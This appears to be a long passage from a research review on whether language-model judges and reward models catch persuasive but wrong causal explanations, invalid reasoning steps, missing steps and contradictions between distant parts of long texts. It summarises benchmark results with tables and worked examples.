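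Their classroom experiment did not fit the pattern. Over several years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about shared knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. The experiment used only one finding, though, and in the online study, ratings differed about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

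Direct comparisons are closer to how reward models learn. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 255 people chose between good and bad explanations. According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. A judge that scores answers higher for having any plausible explanation would have a similar weakness when only the wrong answer has one.

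The comparison between people and models is loose because the people rated how satisfying an explanation was, while the models judged whether an answer was correct. The neuroscience was also irrelevant to the explanation, while the texts that misled the judges in JUPE argued specifically for the answer. But people's preferences matter here because reward models often learn from them. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations and ones with more causal factors. A reward model trained on such preferences could learn to favour an elaborate causal story over a short admission that the data can't identify the cause.

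### From images to causal prose

Several results from JUPE suggest that the problem could be at least as serious for causal explanations. In one test, Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, so that 11 judges had nothing to check the answers against. These judges accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers without an explanation and 63 percent with an ordinary one. That is a rise of 23 points, compared with 17 when the same judges could see the real images. A judge that sees only the manager's two averages is in a similar position, because it has no evidence that could refute a story about faster typing.

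The effect of an explanation also depends on the format of the answer. JUPE normally labels the answer and the explanation separately. When Cai and colleagues merged them into one piece of text, as in a typical chatbot reply, the effect of ordinary explanations on the ratings of wrong answers grew from 14 to 23 points out of 100 for six open judges.

Real evidence can also mislead if it doesn't support the claim. On the questions about everyday scenes, ordinary explanations lowered the average detection rate from 73.0 to 57.5 percent. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it further, to 50.3 percent, even though a box around the wrong object only shows where that object is. The 12-ticket gap in the chatbot's answer could have a similar effect, since it is a true figure that doesn't show what the assistant did.

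Neither study tested whether a judge could recognise a confounder or distinguish an association from an effect. Most questions had short answers that could be checked against an image, a reference work or a calculation. The judges gave verdicts or ratings and were not reward models trained on preferences. The studies also do not show whether a judge that reads an argument closely would find the faulty step.

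The biggest difference is that a judge of a short answer could ignore the explanation and check the answer directly, while a judge of causal prose has to assess the explanation itself. Sometimes the explanation should change the verdict. A judge has good reason to accept the 12 tickets if the chatbot correctly reports that the company chose the users at random, but not if it says only that the assistant saves typing. Both sentences are fluent and support the claim, so either one might well make a judge like those in JUPE more willing to accept it. Neither study tested whether the sentence about random choice would persuade a judge more than the one about typing.

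## Do judges check that each step of an explanation follows?

A judge could check whether each step of an explanation follows from the ones before it. Such a judge would reject the step from "users close 12 more tickets a day" to "the assistant adds 12", however plausible the story about faster typing. Researchers have mostly tested step checking on mathematics, where it is easier to tell whether a step follows. The two main papers use "causality" to mean that a step follows logically from earlier ones.

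### Changing the question or the solution

Xu and colleagues altered the input to four reward models and measured how the scores changed. Two were process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, one that scores steps and one that scores whole solutions. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, GaoKao-2023-En, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

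| Alteration | What the reward model received |
|---|---|
| Question deleted | The solution alone |
| First half deleted | The question and the later steps |
| Last half deleted | The question and the earlier steps |
| All steps deleted | The question and the final answer |
| Question swapped | The solution with another problem's question |
| Numbers changed | The solution, and its question with random new numbers |

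For each question, they sampled 32 solutions and recorded the absolute difference between the original score and the new one. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting all the steps changed them much more, and so did changing the numbers in the question, especially on GSM8K.

They also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions to each problem. The Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem and the weaker Llama model wrote 8. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four of the sets.

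| Writer and reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | First half deleted | Last half deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B (whole solutions) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B (steps) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

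Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and rely on the question less than people had assumed.

### A simpler explanation

All the candidate solutions answer the same question, and a worked solution usually restates most of it. Deleting the question may therefore remove very little information. If so, even a reward model that carefully checks solutions against the question would give nearly the same scores without it.

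The comparison between 66.5 and 66.1 percent also leaves little room for a difference, because a single unselected solution was already right 64.4 percent of the time. Results from the weaker writer are more informative. On its solutions, the reward model that scores whole solutions added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so deleting the question removed more than a quarter of the benefit.

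The other alterations suggest that the models do use the question. Their scores changed a lot when the numbers in the question changed, as they should, because the solution no longer answered it. A model that ignored the question would have given the solution the same score. When questions were swapped, selecting solutions with the Llama reward models gave slightly worse results than no selection at all.

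It is still possible that the models only match surface details, such as whether the same numbers appear in the question and the solution. A better experiment would use questions that share their numbers and nearly all their words:

- Question 1: "A team closed 40 tickets on Monday and 10 more on Tuesday. How many did it close on Tuesday?"
- Question 2: "A team closed 40 tickets on Monday and 10 fewer on Tuesday. How many did it close on Tuesday?"
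- Solution 1: "40 + 10 = 50."
- Solution 2: "40 − 10 = 30."

(In both questions, "more" and "fewer" mean compared with Monday.) Both solutions are correct arithmetic and neither restates the question, so only the question determines which is right. The reward model would score all four pairings, and the test would be

$$D = \left[r(Q_1,S_1) - r(Q_1,S_2)\right] - \left[r(Q_2,S_1) - r(Q_2,S_2)\right]$$

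A model that scores only the solution's coherence gives D = 0, even if it generally scores addition higher. A model that uses the question should give a clearly positive D and score the right solution higher under each question.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a test of this kind on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the first sentence to change the right answer. A model trained on both sentences got 76 to 90 percent of the new answers right for five of the six kinds of change, and 42 percent for the sixth. So a model that could do well without the first sentence may still use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered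 more tasks and found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

In the closest test so far, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026, *Poolwise*) gave six general-purpose reward models chatbot answers paired with the wrong questions. Scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations when the questions were random, and by 1.1 to 2.6 when they were related to the original but asked for something else. These models clearly use the question, but even a related question differs from the original by much more than one word.

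Their results also suggest why deleting the question had so little effect in the mathematics experiment. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every question with the same generic instruction and compared average scores across questions. The correlation with people's average ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The question may matter much more for comparing answers to different questions than for ranking several answers to one. (The generic instruction may also have confused the models, because it differs from their usual input.)

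Reward models for mathematics seem to vary in how much their scores depend on whether a solution matches its question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions. The larger Skywork model's scores fell sharply, while those of a Qwen reward model of the same size hardly changed.

### Small models trained on mathematics

The four reward models were also weak at finding errors, so they say little about the best current judges. ProcessBench, a standard test, asks a model to identify the first wrong step in a solution or to report that there is none. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is

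$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores over four sets of problems for models from both families. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 out of 100 and a Llama-based one scored 26.6, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. On olympiad problems, the Skywork model identified the faulty step in 18 percent of flawed solutions and accepted only 32 percent of sound ones.

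The way developers train these models helps to explain the weakness. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, not whether each step follows. But a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are right. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how errors spread through language models' written reasoning and found that 79.6 percent of them had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0 percent fed into a correct answer.

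*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that even models trained on labels for individual steps often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, in which correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones because even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first mistake.

### One bad step in a sound solution

Mittal and Arike tested stronger models more directly, by prompting them to act as judges. They started with 450 solutions of 8 to 30 steps (median 13) in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. In each one, a language model rewrote a step from the middle so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, it might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", or "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The equation "4! = 24" is true, and is a bad step only because it isn't what the solution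 needs at that point.

In the first experiment, each judge saw the earlier steps and one more step, and decided whether that step followed. The judges also did this for the original steps, which gives their false alarm rates. The last column is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which would be 100 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Judge | Bad steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Difference (points) |
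|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps but had by far the most false alarms. It was about as good as GPT-4.1 at telling bad steps from sound ones (d′, the measure of discrimination used for JUPE, was 2.15 for both), so it caught more bad steps mainly because it was stricter. o4-mini was better than either, with a d′ of 2.66.

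These results are encouraging. All three judges could usually tell whether one step followed when they had to consider only that step.

In the second, harder experiment, each judge got a whole solution and had to identify the first step that didn't follow, or report that every step did.

| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Difference (points) | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
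| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 39.1 | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 | 68.0% |

The detection rates stayed high, but the judges also flagged about half of the sound solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, explains why the difference between the detection rate and this false-alarm rate matters for training. In a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same question, the average training signal is proportional to that difference. If o4-mini's verdicts served as pass-or-fail rewards, the signal would be about 54 percent as strong as with a perfect judge. With GPT-4.1's verdicts, it would be about 34 percent as strong.

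Many of the extra false alarms come from length alone. If o4-mini had checked 13 sound steps separately, with an independent 10.4 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.104)^{13} \approx 0.76$$

The actual rate was 40 percent, so o4-mini was more lenient per step when it had the whole solution. Even so, a judge that rejects any explanation with a flagged step will reject long sound explanations more often than short ones. A process reward model that scores an explanation by its lowest step score has a similar problem.

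The prompts may have caused some of the false alarms too. As printed in the paper, the prompts for both experiments include the solution steps but not the mathematical problem. A sound step that uses a number from the problem could then look unsupported, and the single-step prompt requires all the necessary information to be in the earlier steps. A judge with the problem in its input might do better.

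Other tests have found judges too lenient. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science problems, reports that both process reward models and language models were markedly less accurate on flawed solutions than on sound ones, because they missed errors. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient evidently depends on the material and the instructions, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate from the same test.

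### Noticing an error and locating it

All three of Mittal and Arike's judges flagged flawed solutions far more often than they named the right step. The gap was 26 percentage points for o4-mini and about 32 for the other two. When the judges flagged a flawed solution, the step they named was within two steps of the right one 76 to 81 percent of the time. On average, they named a step 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first suspicious step. The judges may also have picked early steps because they weren't shown the problem, which early steps are probably more likely to rely on.

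Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in process reward models. Without the later steps, a model located the first error in 49.2 percent of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6 percent and missed the error in 13.2 percent. Including the later steps reduced wrong picks to 15.7 percent. They attribute this largely to detours, which are steps that look like mistakes until the solution uses them.

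Real errors may be harder to locate than planted ones. In Mittal and Arike's solutions, the steps after the planted error still follow from the correct step it replaced, so they conflict with the error. A writer who makes a real mistake usually builds on it, so the later steps agree with it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may come well after the step that introduced the error, at a point where its consequences become visible.

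*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's work even when they had a correct solution to compare it with, partly because two solutions to the same problem can take different routes. In one example, the student took six steps and the reference solution took three, and none of the student's intermediate results matched the reference until the student's fourth step.

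The wording of the task also has a large effect. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), QwQ-32B scored 40.1 on olympiad problems from ProcessBench when it had to judge every step, and 65.4 when it had to name the bad step. Mittal and Arike used one fixed prompt for each task and acknowledge that better prompts might remove some of the failures.

Locating the error matters most when training uses scores for individual steps. But a model can judge a step correctly for the wrong reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models often recognised a proof step as valid but cited the wrong earlier equations to justify it.

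### Missing steps

In their third experiment, Mittal and Arike tested whether judges notice gaps. They deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the steps in the middle of each solution and had the judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4, where 3 means most of the relevant steps are present and 2 means several important ones are missing. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

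| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges were too generous at every level, and their ratings correlated only weakly with how complete the solutions were. With 70 percent of the middle steps removed, the rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the reference ratings was 0.33 for both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

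But a rating of about 3 is more reasonable than it sounds, because the deletions affect only the "middle" of a solution. In a typical 13-step solution, the heaviest deletion removes 6 steps and leaves 7. A judge could fairly say that most of the steps are there, although the gaps are serious.

GPT-4.1 was also both a judge and the source of the reference ratings, which could have favoured it. Mittal and Arike reply that o4-mini's ratings were, on average, closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's at every level. This reasonably addresses the concern about favouritism, but it doesn't show that people would have given the same reference ratings. The comparison mainly shows that GPT-4.1 rates incomplete solutions lower when it knows what is missing.

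Judges may overlook gaps in an explanation because they fill them in. In a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution combined two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* suggests that the judges supplied the missing rule because the conclusion seemed plausible.

### When a causal step follows from something false

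Causal explanations in ordinary prose, such as an explanation about office work, contain no mathematical symbols for a judge to check, which makes them similar to the cases that judges found hardest. The bad steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer symbols than the ones it caught. It caught 93 to 95 percent of the steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, but 81 percent of the 37 steps with moderate rewording. Because there were so few reworded steps, the size of the difference is uncertain.

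Prose also leaves far more unstated. "Users close 12 more tickets a day, so the assistant adds 12" follows only if users and non-users would otherwise have closed the same number. A judge that fills gaps as in the logic puzzle would supply that premise and accept the step. A very strict judge would reject almost every step in a good causal explanation, because almost every step relies on background knowledge that the text leaves out. A useful judge would have to identify the missing premise and decide whether the evidence supports it.

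Now suppose the chatbot states the premise outright:

1. The company chose the users at random.
2. Users close 12 more tickets a day than non-users.
3. So the assistant adds about 12 tickets a day.

The third step now follows from the first two, so a perfect step checker would find no fault with the reasoning. But the company gave the assistant mostly to senior staff, so the first step is false and the conclusion is wrong. The checker would also miss a false mechanism. "The assistant drafts replies, drafts save time, and staff use the time to close more tickets" is a sensible chain, but it fails if staff spend the time they save correcting the drafts.

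Mathematics mostly avoids this difficulty because the problem supplies the premises, and a judge can compare the solution with them. Data analysis is closer to the causal case. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that process reward models often missed "silent errors", where a program runs normally but produces a wrong result. The models had only the code and could not check what it did to the data. The paper proposes a judge that can query the data. For the support-staff claim, the equivalent would be access to the company's records of who received the assistant and when.

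## Can judges find contradictions between distant parts of one answer?

A judge that checks one step at a time can miss a contradiction between distant parts of an answer. In the support-staff answer, for example, allocation is random in the second paragraph, but senior staff go first in the ninth. To catch this, a judge has to compare the right two sentences out of very many possible pairs.

### Too many pairs to compare

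A text of n sentences contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences, so a 300-sentence text contains 44,850. A checker that wrongly reported a contradiction in one of every thousand consistent pairs would be very good at judging single pairs, but it would still raise about 45 false alarms on this text.

| Sentences | Pairs | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.05 | 4% |
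| 50 | 1,225 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 300 | 44,850 | 45 | almost 100% |

(The last column assumes that errors on different pairs are independent.) Keeping that chance to 5 percent for the longest text would require a checker that misjudges only about one in 900,000 sound pairs.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tried such a checker on short stories. They used a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, that classifies 91 percent of sentence pairs correctly on a standard test. It compared every pair of sentences in a story and reported a contradiction if any pair seemed to conflict. It judged whole stories correctly 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many of its mistakes were false alarms, because two sentences can conflict in isolation and still be consistent in context. For example, "The team closes 20 tickets a day" and "The team closes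 32 tickets a day" can both be true if the team grew in between.

Judging whether two given sentences conflict is much easier than finding the conflicting pair in an answer. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had language models describe a person or thing, then write a second version of each sentence from a partial prompt such as "He was born". A judge received both versions and decided whether they conflicted. With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 score was about 80 out of 100. This method compares two attempts at the same sentence rather than searching one answer for conflicts, but the result suggests that even 2023 models could usually recognise a contradiction when shown the two sentences side by side.

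Some contradictions don't lie in any pair, like the one about the heights of Jane, Martha and Karen. Suppose an answer contains these three statements, several paragraphs apart:

- Ticket counts started rising in March.
- The assistant caused the rise.
- The company introduced the assistant in May.

Any two of the three statements could be true together, but not all three, because a cause can't come after its effect. To find the contradiction, a judge has to combine all three with background knowledge that the answer never mentions. A text of 300 sentences contains about 4.5 million groups of three.

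Sclar and colleagues define the error in a way that covers such cases. If F is the set of statements in a story, a statement φ is a continuity error when the other statements together imply its opposite:

$$F \setminus \{\varphi\} \Rightarrow \neg\varphi$$

A broader version of the definition adds readers' background beliefs to the other statements. Under this version, each of the three statements in the example is an error, because the other two imply its opposite. So a judge can be certain that an answer contradicts itself without knowing which statement is false.

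### Documents with one planted contradiction

*ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) was an early test of whether models can find contradictions within a whole document. A language model picked a statement in a document and wrote another that contradicted it. The researchers then added the new statement or replaced the original with it, and people checked the results. GPT-4 did best and could outperform people, but the researchers found it unreliable on contradictions that depended on nuance and context.

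The collection has 449 flawed documents and 442 sound ones. They average about 38 sentences, or roughly 700 sentence pairs. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a Llama model on it in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. By majority vote over several answers, GPT-4o flagged about 79 percent of the flawed documents and 30 percent of the sound ones.

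That is far better than guessing (d′ is about 1.3), but the false alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Half of the test documents contain a contradiction, but most real answers probably don't. If one in ten did, fewer than a quarter of the answers the judge flagged would actually contain one.

Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can identify the inconsistent sentence. In their method, the model flags sentences as inconsistent, a program deletes them, and the model rereads the shortened document. This repeats until the model flags no more sentences. The model then reviews the full list of flagged sentences and keeps on it only those it still labels inconsistent.

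The method was better overall at naming the planted sentences than the other prompting methods tested. But its final verdict on whether the document has a contradiction always comes from the first reading. If the model passes a flawed document, the later rounds never happen, and if it flags a sound one, the review can't withdraw the flag.

### A fact from the opening, negated later

In FlawedFictions, their main test, Sclar and colleagues put the two halves of each contradiction far apart on purpose. They had language models build the flawed stories in several steps:

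1. Divide a human-written story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and setting.
3. Choose a fact that matters to the later plot but isn't so central that changing it would make nonsense of the story.
4. Rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false.
5. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

For example, the heroine might be an only child in the first act but have a brother in the later acts. A model then filtered out weak cases, and at least three people checked each remaining one. The researchers kept about 70 percent of those, which left 207 flawed stories, and added 207 unaltered ones. The 414 stories average 731 words, and a second set of 200 fairy tales averages 2,703.

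In the table, "verdict" is the share of stories that a judge correctly classed as flawed or sound. "Verdict and place" gives credit for a flawed story only if the judge also points to a sentence containing the error and a sentence containing the fact it contradicts. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Short stories: verdict | Verdict and place | Longer stories: verdict | Verdict and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
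| "No error" every time | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| DeBERTa on every pair | 53 | 4 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63 | 47 | 45 | 7 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| People | 76 | 68 | – | – |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people on the short stories, and nearly every model was close to chance on the longer ones. With 200 stories, guessing would score between 43 and 57 percent about 95 percent of the time. Only o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose findings a second model checked (60 percent) scored clearly above that range.

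More reasoning made little difference. o1's accuracy on the short stories fell from 71 to 69 percent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. o3-mini's accuracy rose from 55 to 63 percent, but its stricter score fell from 52 to 47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, improving from 66 to 73 percent with extended thinking.

On the longer stories, o3-mini at high effort scored 7 on the stricter measure. A judge gets full credit for every sound story it passes, and just over half of the stories are sound, so o3-mini must have wrongly flagged at least 85 percent of the sound ones. Sclar and colleagues saw reasoning models settle on a wrong suspicion and keep building on it. They also point out that the number of possible suspicions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of sentences, so a model can't write out a check of each one in a long story.

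The models' false alarms often came from misreading the story. They treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency, lost track of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a character who tried on several suits after promising not to try any suit more than once. People raised fewer false alarms than the best models but overlooked more real errors.

The human figures come from nine English students who read 50 of the short stories, so the tie between Claude and people is only approximate. Only the flawed stories switch from human to machine writing after the first act. A judge might therefore identify them by the change in style, although the low scores suggest that this didn't help much. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a limited search found no rerun on models from 2026, which may do much better.

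Sclar and colleagues also had models summarise fairy tales, then checked the summaries for contradictions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a verifier. The judge flagged 31 percent of the original tales and 45 percent of the summaries by GPT-4o, the best summariser. Many of the flags on the originals may be false alarms, but some of the errors in the summaries were real. In one summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku left out that a dragon's brothers woke it, so the dragon was in a year-long sleep and then chasing the prince. A chatbot could create a similar contradiction if it shortened a causal explanation and dropped the event that connects two states.

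### People miss contradictions too

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs that contained contradictory statements, and many didn't notice the contradictions. When recalling the text later, these readers often left out one or both statements or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch think such readers trust too much in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they already believed.

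Distance isn't the only reason readers miss contradictions. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein put the contradictory sentences next to each other and told readers to look for contradictions. Some still missed them and rated their understanding of the text as high.

Readers may also fail to use information they have. In an experiment from *Text validation*, people judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read and overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people were about as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones. They apparently knew the relevant facts but compared them with the new sentence only when asked directly.

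If annotators don't notice that an answer's ninth paragraph contradicts its second, their choices between answers won't train a reward model to penalise the contradiction. Human labels are also unreliable for testing a contradiction checker unless the annotators have plenty of time or someone has shown them where to look.

### A checker for long stories

One way around the pair-counting problem is to compare only the passages most likely to conflict. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a checker that does this, along with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that mostly ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini in four stages:

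1. Extract passages that could conflict with others, using separate prompts for timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narration and style.
2. Compare the extracted passages in pairs and class each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, quote both passages, give their positions and explain the conflict.
4. Put the findings into a report with a standard format.

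If the first stage extracted 20 passages from a text of 300 sentences, the second would have only 190 pairs to compare. But the checker can't find a contradiction if the first stage misses either of the conflicting passages.

To validate the checker, the researchers had another model write 200 stories with five planted errors each. Two professional web novelists also looked for the errors. The table shows the percentage that each found.

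| Planted errors | Found by the checker | Found by the novelists (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 60.5% | 24.2% |
| Factual details | 62.5% | 6.8% |
| Narration and style | 35.0% | 9.0% |
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 20.3% |
| The story's world | 57.0% | 9.0% |
| All | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The checker found four times as many errors as the novelists. However, the novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their results are a weak measure of what a careful reader could find. The checker missed 45 percent of the planted errors, which is a better measure of its quality.

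Of the checker's 622 reports, 550 matched a planted error, a precision of 88 percent. The other 72 average 0.36 per story, though some may be real errors that the writing model made by accident. Precision is probably lower on ordinary stories, because they give the checker fewer errors to find. On stories that models had written normally, it reported between 0.09 and 0.84 errors per story on average, so even a small number of false alarms could make up a large share of the reports. A test on stories known to have no errors would settle this, but every validation story had planted errors.

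Li, Guo and colleagues give each model's result as errors per 10,000 words, averaged over its stories:

| Writing model | Reported errors per 10,000 words | Average story length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.66 | 1,624 |

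The differences between models are large enough that they probably reflect real differences in consistency. GPT-5 had about one reported error per 90,000 words, so contradictions may be rare in strong models' long stories, even allowing for the ones the checker missed.

The number of errors rose roughly linearly with length, although the number of pairs of sentences rises with the square of length. Perhaps models mostly contradict a few important facts. The checker may also miss a larger share of the contradictions in longer stories, which would make the rise look less steep than it is.

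The two halves of a contradiction were often far apart. For six of the seven kinds of error that the researchers mapped, on average the fact appeared about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story and the contradiction came 34 to 49 percent of the way through. The average gap was 31 percent of the story for geography (about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story) and 30 percent for dates and seasons, but only 5 percent for slips between first and third person. These figures cover only the contradictions that the checker found, so they would be misleading if it were worse at finding widely separated ones.

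In the writing of two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12 and 19 percent higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning that the models were less certain which word to write next. A developer could use entropy to decide which passages to check first. A judge that receives only the finished text doesn't have the entropy values.

### Judging a long answer as a whole

Reward models usually score an entire answer at once, without a separate search for contradictions. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the position of an error affects such a judgment. They took answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and inserted one wrong fact or harmful statement per 1,000 tokens. They put correct or harmless statements in the same places in a second copy of each answer, which the judge was supposed to prefer.

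GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, became less accurate as answers got longer and did worst when the errors were in the middle. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork was little affected by length but did best when the errors were near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that it does better near the end because the two texts in each of its training pairs start with the same prompt and differ only later.

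The inserted errors were false or harmful in themselves, so a judge didn't have to compare distant passages to find them. But to detect a contradiction, a judge has to take both statements into account, so one that gives little weight to some positions may miss it. In the support-staff answer, the false statement about random allocation is in the second of ten paragraphs, where Skywork's model would be less likely to penalise it.

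*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted judges with human experts on even longer texts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,966 outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories. The researchers tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, and gave each up to four kinds of guidance. Average agreement with the experts was 56 percent. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67 percent.

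Rubrics helped with some kinds of text and hurt with others. The table gives averages over all the judges, some calculated from the published results.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement, no guidance | Agreement, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 55% | 71% |
| Research reports, original layout | 42% | 48% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% |
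| Creative writing | 58% | 58% |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 55% | 55% |
| Medical reviews, insight | 52% | 48% |

Reference material helped most when it contained something definite to compare with. It raised agreement from 55 to 82 percent on whether a final answer was correct. Accuracy fell steadily with length for only three of the six sources of text, so length alone didn't explain the judges' difficulties.

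In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered simulation software at length but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge that gives this much credit for broad coverage could overlook a sentence that undermines the rest of the answer.

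These results measure agreement about overall quality, which includes taste and specialist knowledge. They don't show how often the judges missed contradictions. Experts can reasonably disagree about which story is better, but they usually agree on whether an answer says both that a company chose people at random and that it gave senior staff priority. So checking for contradictions may be easier than LongJudgeBench suggests, as long as the judge is told to look for them.

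### Requiring the judge to cite both facts

A study from August 2026 found much better agreement with people by giving judges a narrower task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, had 12 models write interactive stories of up to 20 steps, with a simulated player choosing an action at each step. Three judges then checked every step against everything before it. To report a contradiction, a judge had to:

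- identify the earlier fact
- identify the new claim that conflicts with it
- explain why both can't be true
- confirm that nothing in the story accounts for the change.

A judge could also answer "uncertain". On 120 stories that people had labelled, the majority verdict of the three judges matched the human label 85.7 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 81.3 to 90.1). Balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and sound stories equal weight, was 82.0 percent, so the detection rate was 64 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate.

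Several features of the task probably helped. The task identifies which step is new, so the judge makes 20 comparisons, each between one step and the story so far. The judge also gets a list of characters, relationships and facts that are true at the start. The rule about unexplained changes excludes sentences that conflict only out of context, such as the two ticket counts for a team that grew.

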